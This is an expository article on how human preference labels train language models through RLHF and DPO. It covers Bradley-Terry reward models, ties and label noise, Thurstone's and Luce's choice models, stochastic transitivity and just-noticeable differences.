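# Indifference, intransitivity and discrimination limits in human preference data for alignment

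## How a comparison of two answers becomes a training signal

Developers train large language models partly on human judgments of quality. A person, called the annotator, reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the recorded choice form a preference pair. Training on many thousands of these pairs shifts a language model toward the kind of answer that annotators picked. This method is generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually first use the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives any single answer a numerical score. The scores then guide the language model's training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

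Comparisons suit this purpose because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparisons work best when the answers visibly differ. In many pairs they hardly differ, and some labels record a choice that the same person would not make again or that other people would not share. Psychologists studied such judgments long before anyone trained language models on them.

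As of 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of reward. Developers increasingly use programs to check answers where they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model trained with several kinds of reward. Programs compared the final state of a simulated workplace database with the correct one, a language model judged whether answers followed subtle instructions, and a reward model scored chat responses. NVIDIA trained that reward model largely on human comparisons, some from its own HelpSteer3 dataset and some from Arena, a public site where visitors vote between models'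 answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same data.

Less is public about the leading companies. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among its reinforcement learning material, and ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues company policies, quotes an Anthropic document on paid workers who help through "preference selection". Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and model-generated preferences. Leaderboards such as Arena's also use human comparisons, and the comparisons matter for personalization, where one person's preferences matter more than the average. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) is one paper on reward models that developers can adjust after training.

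### One pair and its label

In a conversation from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply is "What kind of running are you interested in?" The other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset marks the first as chosen. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives the pair as an example of answers that people might well consider tied.

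Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic gathered the data. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one to continue with. The researchers largely relied on the workers' intuition about what "helpful" meant. Workers also indicated the strength of their preference on a scale that Lambert gives as eight points with no middle, so they could not record a tie (Arena has offered a tie button). Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest available preference, then dropped the strengths and gave the remaining comparisons equal weight. According to Anthropic's notes on the published files, each line holds two texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected".

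Since the running pair passed this filter, somebody must have marked more than the faintest preference between its two questions, which is odd because they are nearly interchangeable. Perhaps "program" seemed vague beside a question about running, but the files don't include a reason.

### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, written r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a rule with roots in the psychology of choice, connects those numbers to choices:

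$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the choice probability, the chance that A is chosen over B. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a choice probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 3 gives 95%. The formula does not specify whether the repeated judgments come from one person or many. When a dataset pools single judgments from many workers, it is natural to read the probability as how often A is chosen across the pool.

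To fit the scores, developers minimize the average of a loss over the dataset D, where y_w is the chosen answer in each pair and y_l the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss for a single pair is log 2, about 0.69, when the margin is zero, and it keeps falling without reaching a minimum as the margin grows in the label's favor. Training on one label therefore pushes the two scores apart without limit unless contrary labels counteract it. If ten workers had judged the pair in the running example and split evenly, the loss would be lowest at a margin of exactly zero. Because that pair has only one label, the contrary labels have to come from other conversations in which workers chose between similar questions and made the opposite choice.

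In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders and averaged the ten margins for every pair. For the running example, the mean is 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Wang and colleagues call this average "preference strength", as do Liu and colleagues, but the term is easy to misread because no person rated the pair at 0.0027. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the mean corresponds to a choice probability of 50.07%, and one standard deviation either way covers roughly 45% to 55%. Another pair compares a refusal to reveal a singer's home address with a reply that provides one. Its mean margin is 9.16, which corresponds to a choice probability of 99.99%. For a pair about studying for a test, the mean is −5.86, so on average the ten models score the rejected answer far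 above the chosen one, even though that label was in their training data.

Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities predicted from these margins matched the rates at which workers actually chose each answer. Calibration describes large groups of pairs, so it doesn't guarantee that the prediction for any single pair is reliable. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest, and 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 may share some tendencies with the reward models, so the check is not fully independent.

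A margin near zero may mean that two answers are nearly the same, but it may also mean that annotators contradicted each other about answers that plainly differ. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in growing shares of four datasets. The reward models' predicted probabilities moved toward one half, while their accuracy held up fairly well until the researchers had flipped 30–40% of the labels. For the running pair, the wording of the replies favors the explanation that they are nearly the same.

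Leaderboards use the same logistic curve in different units. Bai and colleagues convert one unit of reward margin into about 174 points on chess's Elo scale, so the running pair's margin equals half an Elo point. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings, lists the top two models of mid-November at 1527 and 1520. Under the standard Elo formula, voters would pick the leader over the runner-up about 51% of the time.

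### From scores to a changed model

In the last stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

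Here π_θ is the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities over answers, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π_θ has moved from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the model among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves some variety, because the reward alone would favor giving only a few top-scoring answers.

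The same β determines how much a small margin matters. At the optimum of this objective, the odds of one answer against another equal the reference model's odds multiplied by e raised to the power (margin / β). Suppose β is 0.1. A margin of 0.0027 then changes the odds between the two running replies by less than 3%. But a developer normally has one reward model and not the average of ten, and a margin of 0.22, one standard deviation out, multiplies the odds by nine. Which of two interchangeable questions the finished model tends to ask could then depend on the random order of the reward model's training data. (Real training stops short of the optimum and often rescales the rewards, so the nine is only an indication of scale.)

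This matters little for this one user, but a small difference that recurs across thousands of pairs is a concern. One of the replies in the running example opens with "Sure", and Lambert lists the disproportionate influence of an answer's opening words among the known biases of preference data.

DPO reaches for the same goal with a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

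Here ρ(y) is the probability of an answer y under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the reference model. The other symbols are the same as in the earlier formulas. The expression is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward replaced by an implicit reward, β times the logarithm of ρ(y). Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit rewards still order wrongly.

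At the first step the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1, every implicit margin is 0, and every pair has a weight of one half. The running pair starts with the same weight as the pair about the singer's address, and the stored label contains nothing that could distinguish them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that a model trained to the optimum favors the chosen answer only if the true margin, divided by β, exceeds any log-probability advantage the reference model gives the rejected answer. They present this as a limit on the equivalence of DPO and RLHF, although they accept that the RLHF optimum also favors the rejected answer in the same cases. When two answers are nearly tied, even a slight reference preference for the rejected one can violate the condition. With a true margin of 0.0027 and β at 0.1, the condition fails if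 the reference model makes the rejected answer 3% more probable than the chosen one.

### What one bit leaves out

A stored label of "chosen" and "rejected" is one bit of information. It omits the strength of the preference, even when the worker entered one, as at Anthropic. It cannot show whether the worker would choose the same way next week, or whether a second worker would agree. It is also weak evidence of the probability that the worker would choose answer A over answer B, because a single click for A is only 1.8 times as likely from someone who picks A nine times in ten as from someone who picks at random.

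Some datasets record more than which answer was preferred. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to train reward models, has four annotations for each comparison, a mark for clear or slight preference, and the annotators' justifications. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that three to five annotators score both answers from 1 to 5 in HelpSteer2. If each annotator judges a pair only once, the data cannot show whether any of them would repeat the judgment. A pipeline can also discard a tie at a later stage. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score and ranks the pair from 1 to 6. When the two helpfulness scores are equal, a tiebreaker separates them by the ranking's distance from 3.5.

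Four different situations can lie behind an uncertain label.

| Situation | Example | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference: one person's choice probability is close to one half | Over ten showings of the running replies, an annotator picks each about five times. | Many repeats by one person |
| Inconsistency: one person's judgments of a pair conflict across occasions or questions | An annotator chooses the first reply, then gives the second a higher rating an hour later. | A second judgment, or a second question |
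| Disagreement: different people choose differently | Beginners always pick the first reply and experienced runners always pick the second. | Several annotators, ideally with repeats |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A | An annotator picks A over B for detail, B over C for warmth, and C over A for brevity. | All three comparisons |

Near-indifference usually produces inconsistency, but a person with a firm view can also be inconsistent, through a slip or because a new question draws attention to another aspect of the answers. An even split among ten annotators might come from ten people who do not care or from two camps of five who care a great deal. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives the two answers equal rewards in both cases. Either answer will do if the annotators are indifferent, but if they are divided, either answer will disappoint half of them, and a developer might prefer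 to ask the user or to personalize. The reward model cannot represent a cycle of preferences at all, since no three numbers can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They doubt that many labels express a preference at all, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion and construct preferences on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random errors in both directions would mostly cancel out in a large enough pool, so a shift of that size suggests that the inconsistent answers leaned one way. It is less clear how much of that lean was error, because removing annotators also changes whose values the labels represent.

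## Why repeated choices vary: Thurstone's and Luce's models

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, cite an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects did not repeat their choice when offered the same options again. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two things lie on a scale. The more evenly someone's choices split between them, the closer together they are. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce reached almost the same formula from a different starting point. The Bradley-Terry model is Luce's formula applied to pairs, and it treats every comparison as equally noisy. Thurstone had a version with the same simplification, and he warned against using it without testing it.

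### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposes that a specimen evokes an impression of some degree of excellence each time a person looks at it. The impression fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Shown two specimens, the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. (People may not notice very small differences, a complication that Thurstone set aside and that the next section takes up.)

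The standard deviation of a specimen's impressions is its "discriminal dispersion". It is large for an ambiguous specimen, which looks good on Monday and mediocre on Tuesday. Thurstone defined the scale's units as whatever spacing makes the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The definition can still fail, because a spacing that works for one specimen should also work for its neighbors. Thurstone later called the unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but stressed that the law allows checks of internal consistency.

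Suppose the impressions of A and B have means S_A and S_B, dispersions σ_A and σ_B, and correlation c. The difference between two such impressions is also normal, and A wins whenever the difference is positive, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_A - S_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2c\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The numerator is the gap in quality. The denominator is the noise in the comparison, and it depends on both specimens and on how their impressions move together. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens at once, which makes the correlation positive. The shared mood then cancels out and the choices become more consistent. A contrast effect, where one fine specimen makes the other look worse, pushes the correlation the other way.

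The full formula has too many unknowns to use. If every pair has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than observed proportions. If all pairs share one correlation, n specimens give 2n − 1 unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 proportions, so an experimenter needs at least five specimens and repeated comparisons of all ten pairs. Typical preference data has only two answers and one judgment per comparison, which is too little to meet this requirement.

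Thurstone therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, sets the correlation to zero and makes all dispersions equal. With the common dispersion as the unit, the law shrinks to

$$S_A - S_B = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}\big(P(A \succ B)\big)$$

Thurstone thought this adequate for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that the assumption of equal dispersions "should not be made without experimental test."

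In its basic form, Thurstone's law applies to one person who judges each pair many times. He extended it to groups in which each member judges each pair once, provided the group does not split over particular features of the items being compared. A pool of beginners and experienced runners who want different replies to a question about running would break that condition.

### Luce's axiom and the ratio rule

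Luce said nothing about impressions. His choice axiom constrains the choice frequencies themselves. Let p_C(A) be the probability that someone picks A from a full set of options C, and p_S(A) the probability that they pick it from a smaller set S inside C. In the form that Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, uses, with no probability equal to zero or one, the axiom requires

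$$p_S(A) = \frac{p_C(A)}{\sum_{B \in S} p_C(B)}$$

In Luce's model, removing options doesn't change the odds among those that remain. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad from the full menu, they will also pick soup twice as often when soup and salad are the only choices.

The ratio rule follows at once. Give each option a value v(A) equal to p_C(A), and the axiom reads

$$p_S(A) = \frac{v(A)}{\sum_{B \in S} v(B)}$$

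Multiplying every value by the same constant doesn't change the choice probabilities, so only ratios of values matter. With two options, the probability of choosing A over B is v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). If we define the reward as the logarithm of the value, so that v(A) = e^{r(A)}, and divide the top and bottom by e^{r(A)}, we get the logistic function of the reward margin, r(A) - r(B). This is the Bradley-Terry model.

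Bradley and Terry published this model in 1952, seven years before Luce's book. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed it in 1929, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. Luce's axiom gives a reason to believe the model.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe Bradley-Terry as a model of odds. If annotators prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1 and B to C at 2 to 1, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C at 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C.

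### Gumbel noise and the two curves

Luce's rule also fits Thurstone's story, with a different distribution of impressions. Suppose the impression of A is a fixed score r(A) plus random noise X, and the noise has the Gumbel distribution:

$$P(X < x) = e^{-e^{-x}}$$

This curve has a longer tail on the right and is a limiting distribution for the largest of many random draws. Yellott credits Holman and Marley with proving that, when impressions vary according to this curve, choosing the option with the largest impression gives exactly the ratio rule for sets of any size.

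The proof is easiest to follow with alarm clocks. Gumbel noise is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, the kind of time one waits for an event that is equally likely at every moment. The largest impression therefore corresponds to the shortest wait. Give each option a clock that rings at a random moment, at an average rate of v = e^r. The chance that A's clock rings first is

$$\int_0^\infty v_A e^{-v_A t}\, e^{-v_B t}\, dt = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B}$$

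The integral adds up, over all times t, the chance that A rings at t and B has not yet rung. If the impressions are independent Gumbel variables, the difference between them follows the logistic curve, just as the difference between two normal variables follows the normal curve.

The two curves barely differ. Dividing the reward margin by 1.702 before applying the normal curve, as in the table below, brings them as close together as possible.

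| Reward margin | Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | Normal (Case V, rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% |

For uncertain pairs, the choice between Thurstone's and Luce's models hardly matters. At a margin of 1, an experimenter would need nearly 9,000 repeats of the same comparison before the gap between the two models' curves reached two standard errors.

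The choice of curve matters more for lopsided pairs. At a margin of 5, the logistic curve predicts that the weaker answer wins about one time in 150, and the normal curve about one in 600. If an annotator accidentally picks the weaker answer in a pair with a margin of 10, that label adds a loss of 10 under the logistic curve and about 20 under the normal one, so logistic training penalizes such mistakes less. Ameli and colleagues note that statisticians typically prefer the logistic form because its heavier tails fit real data better and because it is convenient.

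Yellott proves that other noise distributions also produce logistic differences, so even a perfect logistic fit to pairwise choices would not show that the noise in people's judgments is Gumbel. Only choices among three or more options can show that.

### Quality and noise in one number

In Thurstone's law, the choice probability depends on the quality gap divided by the noise, as it does in the logistic curve if its noise may vary. Two answers could differ by 1 unit of quality with noise of 1 unit, or by 3 units with noise of 3. In both cases, the logistic curve predicts that annotators pick the better answer 73% of the time. Collecting more judgments of that pair gives a more precise estimate of this percentage but cannot show which case produced it.

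In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone works through an example with three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. The standard deviation of judges' impressions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. Specimen B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B. Judges then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the gap in quality between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. The printed paper inverts this last ratio, which contradicts its own premises. Thurstone thought it was probably safe to assume equal standard deviations for lifted weights, which look alike and which careful experimenters even keep at the same temperature. He thought equal standard deviations were unlikely for English compositions, which are the closest thing in his paper to a chatbot's answers.

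The helpfulness reward models that Bai and colleagues trained predicted choice rates well, but a margin of 1 can be the calibrated prediction both for a small difference in quality that people judge carefully and for a large one that they judge badly. A calibrated margin measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, and it measures how much better that answer is only if the noise in their judgments is constant.

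Suppose two annotators agree completely on quality: answer A is 1 unit better than B, and B is 1 unit better than C. One annotator is careful and judges with noise of one third of a unit, while the other is hasty and judges with noise of 2 units. Each follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with margins equal to the quality gap divided by the annotator's noise. Each judges every pair equally often, and a reward model that assumes constant noise is trained on their pooled labels.

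| Comparison | Careful annotator | Hasty annotator | Pooled labels | Bradley-Terry fit to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, or B over C | 95.3% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 75.1% |
| A over C | 99.8% | 73.1% | 86.4% | 90.1% |

The fitted margin between neighboring answers is 1.10. Training on the careful annotator alone would give 3, and training on the hasty one alone would give 0.5. The fit also mispredicts every row, because a mixture of two logistic curves is not a logistic curve. As Butler and Whelan explain, the fit does match each answer's total number of wins. It predicts too few wins for A over B and too many for A over C, and these errors cancel in A's total.

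The errors in the table are modest, but larger ones arise if the annotators divide the work by subject. If the careful annotator labels all the coding prompts and the hasty one all the travel prompts, and the true gap is 1 unit in every pair, the reward model learns a margin of 3 for code and 0.5 for travel. With β at 1, the reinforcement learning optimum then multiplies the odds of the better answer by 20 for code and by only 1.6 for travel, even though nobody decided that coding quality mattered more.

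A developer can correct for this by recording who made each judgment and giving both annotators some of the same pairs. The careful annotator's margins will be six times the hasty one's on every shared pair, which shows the developer their relative noise. Shared pairs do not help when the noise comes from the pair itself. Two long technical answers with different strengths may be hard for everyone to compare, and then every annotator's choice probabilities move toward one half. *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* treats this as the normal situation, with the precision of a comparison depending on the features of the two options.

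McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, observes that one person who draws new tastes for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different tastes who each choose once. The apparent noise in pooled labels may therefore come entirely from stable differences between people.

### Debreu's buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, which teachers such as Rodríguez now present with a train, a red bus and a blue bus. A traveler is indifferent between bus and train and does not care about color, so when offered any two of the three, the traveler picks each half the time. Under the ratio rule, all three must then have the same value, and the traveler should take each a third of the time when all are available. But a second bus of another color is unlikely to persuade anyone to give up the train, so the train should keep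 about half the trips and the buses should share the rest.

The error grows with the number of duplicates. In an example from Gul and colleagues, each of three buses is chosen over the train 60% of the time, and a traveler offered all four takes each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. From the same pairwise figures, the ratio rule gives the train 2/11, or 18%. Economists call this the duplicates problem. It does not arise when every option is duplicated the same number of times. In Yellott's example, someone chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then between equal numbers of identical cups of each. Under the axiom, the chance of choosing coffee stays the same.

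This problem doesn't arise when annotators see only two answers at a time, but it does when they pick the best of several or rank them. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO can train on rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which applies the ratio rule to the top choice, then to the best of what remains, and so on. Suppose a language model produces four replies to the user who wants a running routine: three interchangeable questions and one complete plan. Half the annotators want a question and half want the plan. The plan wins 50% of the time and each question about 17%, so the ratio rule gives the plan three times the value of any one question, which is a reward margin of 1.10. The rule then predicts that the plan would beat a question in 75% of direct comparisons, although it would actually win only 50%.

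Samples from one language model often resemble each other, so this is a realistic danger wherever developers collect choices from larger sets. Developers can remove near-duplicates before annotators see the set, or ask for pairwise choices instead. Gul and colleagues propose a different formula, in which the chooser first picks an attribute, such as "bus", and then an option that has it.

### Strong and moderate stochastic transitivity

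Near-duplicates also cause problems in pairwise data. In L. J. Savage's version of the objection, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one but still cannot decide between the bicycle with the bell and the pony.

In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) use this case to compare three conditions on choice probabilities. Each condition applies when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

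| Condition | Requirement on how often A beats C | If A beats B 60% and B beats C 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half the time | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | More often than the smaller of the two rates, unless all three rates are equal | More than 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as the larger of the two rates | At least 80% |

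(He and Natenzon's strong condition also requires a strict increase when both rates exceed one half. Many writers let the moderate condition hold when the third rate merely equals the smaller one.)

Any model with one score per option and constant noise implies the strong condition. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, both score margins are zero or positive. The margin of A over C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger margin always means a higher choice probability. The Bradley-Terry model also determines the exact probability that A beats C from the other two probabilities. In the table's example, the odds are 1.5 for A over B and 4 for B over C, so the odds of A over C are their product, 6, and A must beat C 85.7% of the time. Thurstone's Case V gives 86.3%.

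The child with the bicycles violates the strong condition, and annotators may well do the same with model answers. Suppose they choose an answer with its typo corrected over the original 95% of the time, and split evenly between the original and a completely different answer. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these rates must also assign the corrected version a 95% chance of being chosen over the different answer, even though correcting a typo would probably have little effect on that choice.

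Thurstone's general formula avoids this conclusion because it includes the correlation between impressions. Suppose all three answers have a dispersion of 1, and the impressions of the two near-identical versions have a correlation of 0.98. The noise in comparing those two is then only 0.2, so a quality gap of 0.33 is enough for a 95% choice rate. Against the unrelated answer, the correlation is zero and the noise is 1.41, so the same gap gives a choice rate of 59%. If people judge this way, a reward model with constant noise will exaggerate small visible edits relative to differences of substance.

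Ambiguity alone can have the same effect. In another of Thurstone's examples, B and C are equally good but C is harder to evaluate. Judges prefer B to A perhaps 90 or 95% of the time and C to A only 70 or 80%, although they split evenly between B and C.

He and Natenzon prove that moderate transitivity holds whenever choice probability is an increasing function of the quality gap between two options divided by a distance between them. Conversely, any moderately transitive set of choice probabilities over finitely many options can be represented this way. The denominator in Thurstone's model, which measures the noise in the comparison, is such a distance. When all the choice probabilities differ, moderate transitivity rules out a third of the rankings of those probabilities that weak transitivity allows for three options, more than three quarters for four options, and over 94% for five.

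The product rule is a simple test of the Bradley-Terry model. If the model holds, multiplying the choice probabilities around a loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) gives the same result as multiplying them in the opposite direction. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* extends the rule to larger sets. The results of Tversky and Russo's 1969 experiment with rectangles, which He and Natenzon reproduce, violate the rule. Prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. For the same difference in area, they were right 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% when they were not. They split evenly between the two smaller rectangles, which had equal areas. The products are 0.14 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Essays and chatbot answers vary in similarity at least as much as rectangles do, although judging prose is a more complex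 task than judging area.

Running this check on model answers requires repeated judgments of at least three answers to the same prompt. A dataset with one label on one pair per prompt cannot reveal a violation, and the assumption usually goes untested in such datasets. Yang and colleagues (2026) assume the Bradley-Terry model in their proofs and describe it as standard throughout the RLHF literature.

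Arena's data allow more scrutiny because its visitors compare the same chatbots thousands of times. Ameli and colleagues analyzed these votes, more than two million in the site's first year across over 150 models. They kept the logistic curve but gave each pair of chatbots its own noise term, built from the two variances and the covariance as in Thurstone's law. The votes determine measures of how dissimilar two chatbots are, but not unique values for the covariances. But a chatbot's score averages over many prompts, so even a good fit to Arena's rankings would not show whether the assumption of constant noise holds for two particular answers.

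## When a difference is too small to notice

People comparing two items often say that they can't tell, although Thurstone assumed that they pick whichever makes the stronger impression, however slight the difference. If differences below some threshold have no effect on judgment, a label from someone who can't tell is random, and a developer can discard it without loss. If choices instead become gradually less reliable as the difference shrinks, but never completely random, the label still carries a little information. Psychologists have argued over these two possibilities since the nineteenth century, mostly using experiments on weights, lights and sounds.

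### Measuring the threshold

To measure how finely someone judges weight, an experimenter hands them two objects, say of 100 and 104 grams, and asks which is heavier. The person must pick one even if they can't tell, which makes the task a two-way forced choice. The experimenter repeats the question many times in random order, then does the same with other pairs, such as 100 and 102 grams or 100 and 108. The share of correct answers, plotted against the difference in weight, is the psychometric curve. It starts at 50%, because someone who feels no difference is still right half the time by guessing, and climbs toward 100%.

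The curve is smooth, so it has no obvious point where the difference becomes noticeable. Psychologists pick one by convention, often 75% correct, and call the difference at that point the just-noticeable difference (JND). A person who detects a difference on half the trials and guesses on the rest would score 75%. One reliable measurement takes 100 to 150 trials, according to *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise* (Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent, 2026).

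The size of a just noticeable difference (JND) depends on how often people must judge a difference correctly for it to count as noticeable. A 75% criterion means odds of 3 to 1. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the reward margin is the logarithm of the odds, so one JND is ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% criterion would exactly double it. *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) explains that Gustav Fechner defined the JND as the smallest difference that people always judge correctly. His criterion would make the JND infinite on this scale, because the logistic curve never reaches 100%.

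A difference that annotators barely notice can still have a large effect on training. When two answers differ in reward by ln 3, annotators pick the worse one one time in four, yet that margin multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 59,000 at the reinforcement learning optimum with β at 0.1.

### Weber's law and Fechner's scale

In the 1840s Ernst Weber compared weights and the lengths of lines, and found that the JND grows in proportion to the stimulus. If someone can just tell 110 grams from 100, they need about 220 grams to notice a difference from 200. In symbols, with I for the intensity of the stimulus and ΔI for the JND,

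$$\frac{\Delta I}{I} = k$$

The constant k is the Weber fraction, 10% in this example. Aguilar and colleagues treat values from 5% to 20% as common in perception.

The step that bears Fechner's name goes from these thresholds to a scale of sensation. It counts every JND as an equal increase in what the person feels. Starting from 100 grams, with a Weber fraction of 10%, the steps come at 110, 121 and 133 grams. It takes a little over seven of them to double the weight, whether from 100 to 200 grams or from 200 to 400. Sensation S would then grow with the logarithm of the stimulus:

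$$S(b) - S(a) = K \log\frac{b}{a}$$

Just-noticeable differences (JNDs) do not necessarily all feel equally large. Like a reward margin, a JND depends on the noise as well as on the difference itself. Suppose that sensation grows in direct proportion to weight, with noise equal to 10% of the sensation. Now suppose instead that it grows as the square root of weight, with noise equal to 5% of the sensation. The formulas that Aguilar and colleagues use give a JND of 10% of the weight in both cases. Counting JNDs therefore produces a logarithmic scale in both cases, although neither sensation is logarithmic.

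Experiments have also cast doubt on the counting method. *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* describes earlier work in which researchers added up the JNDs for two different sounds but could not predict from the totals how loud each seemed.

Dzhafarov and Colonius defend Fechner against part of this criticism. They find two derivations of the logarithmic law in his book, and neither uses JNDs. Both start from the principle that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and assume that felt differences add up along the scale. Fechner treated the counting of JNDs as an approximation. Dzhafarov and Colonius also stress that Weber's law and the equality of JNDs are logically independent, so evidence for Weber's law isn't evidence that JNDs feel equal. This shows that Fechner's reasoning wasn't confused, but the ratio principle is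 an assumption about sensation that a threshold experiment can't confirm.

A Bradley-Terry reward model treats differences between answers as equal if annotators notice them equally often, and it adds these differences together. If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the model places each pair one just-noticeable difference (JND) apart, which is 1.10 in log-odds, and so places A and C 2.20 apart. The assumption of equal differences can fail. Judges of Thurstone's handwriting specimens noticed two differences equally often, although one was 1.5 times as large as the other.

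Aguilar and colleagues used simulations to test a possible remedy called difference scaling. An observer sees three clearly different stimuli and judges whether the step from the first to the second is larger than the step from the second to the third. Noise makes single judgments vary, but it doesn't change the average difference between the steps. The method recovered the true scale in most cases, but made a systematic error where sensation rose very steeply and the noise was large. For chatbot answers, the equivalent question is whether A improves on B by more than B improves on C, which is hard to judge because the annotator has to keep three texts in mind.

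### Luce's semiorders

Economic theory usually assumes that indifference is transitive: if someone is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, they are indifferent between A and C. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out that this can't be right if just-noticeable differences (JNDs) are larger than zero. Luce had built a theory of preference around this problem three years before he published the choice axiom. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), he described preferences with a threshold, where differences in value below the threshold leave a person indifferent.

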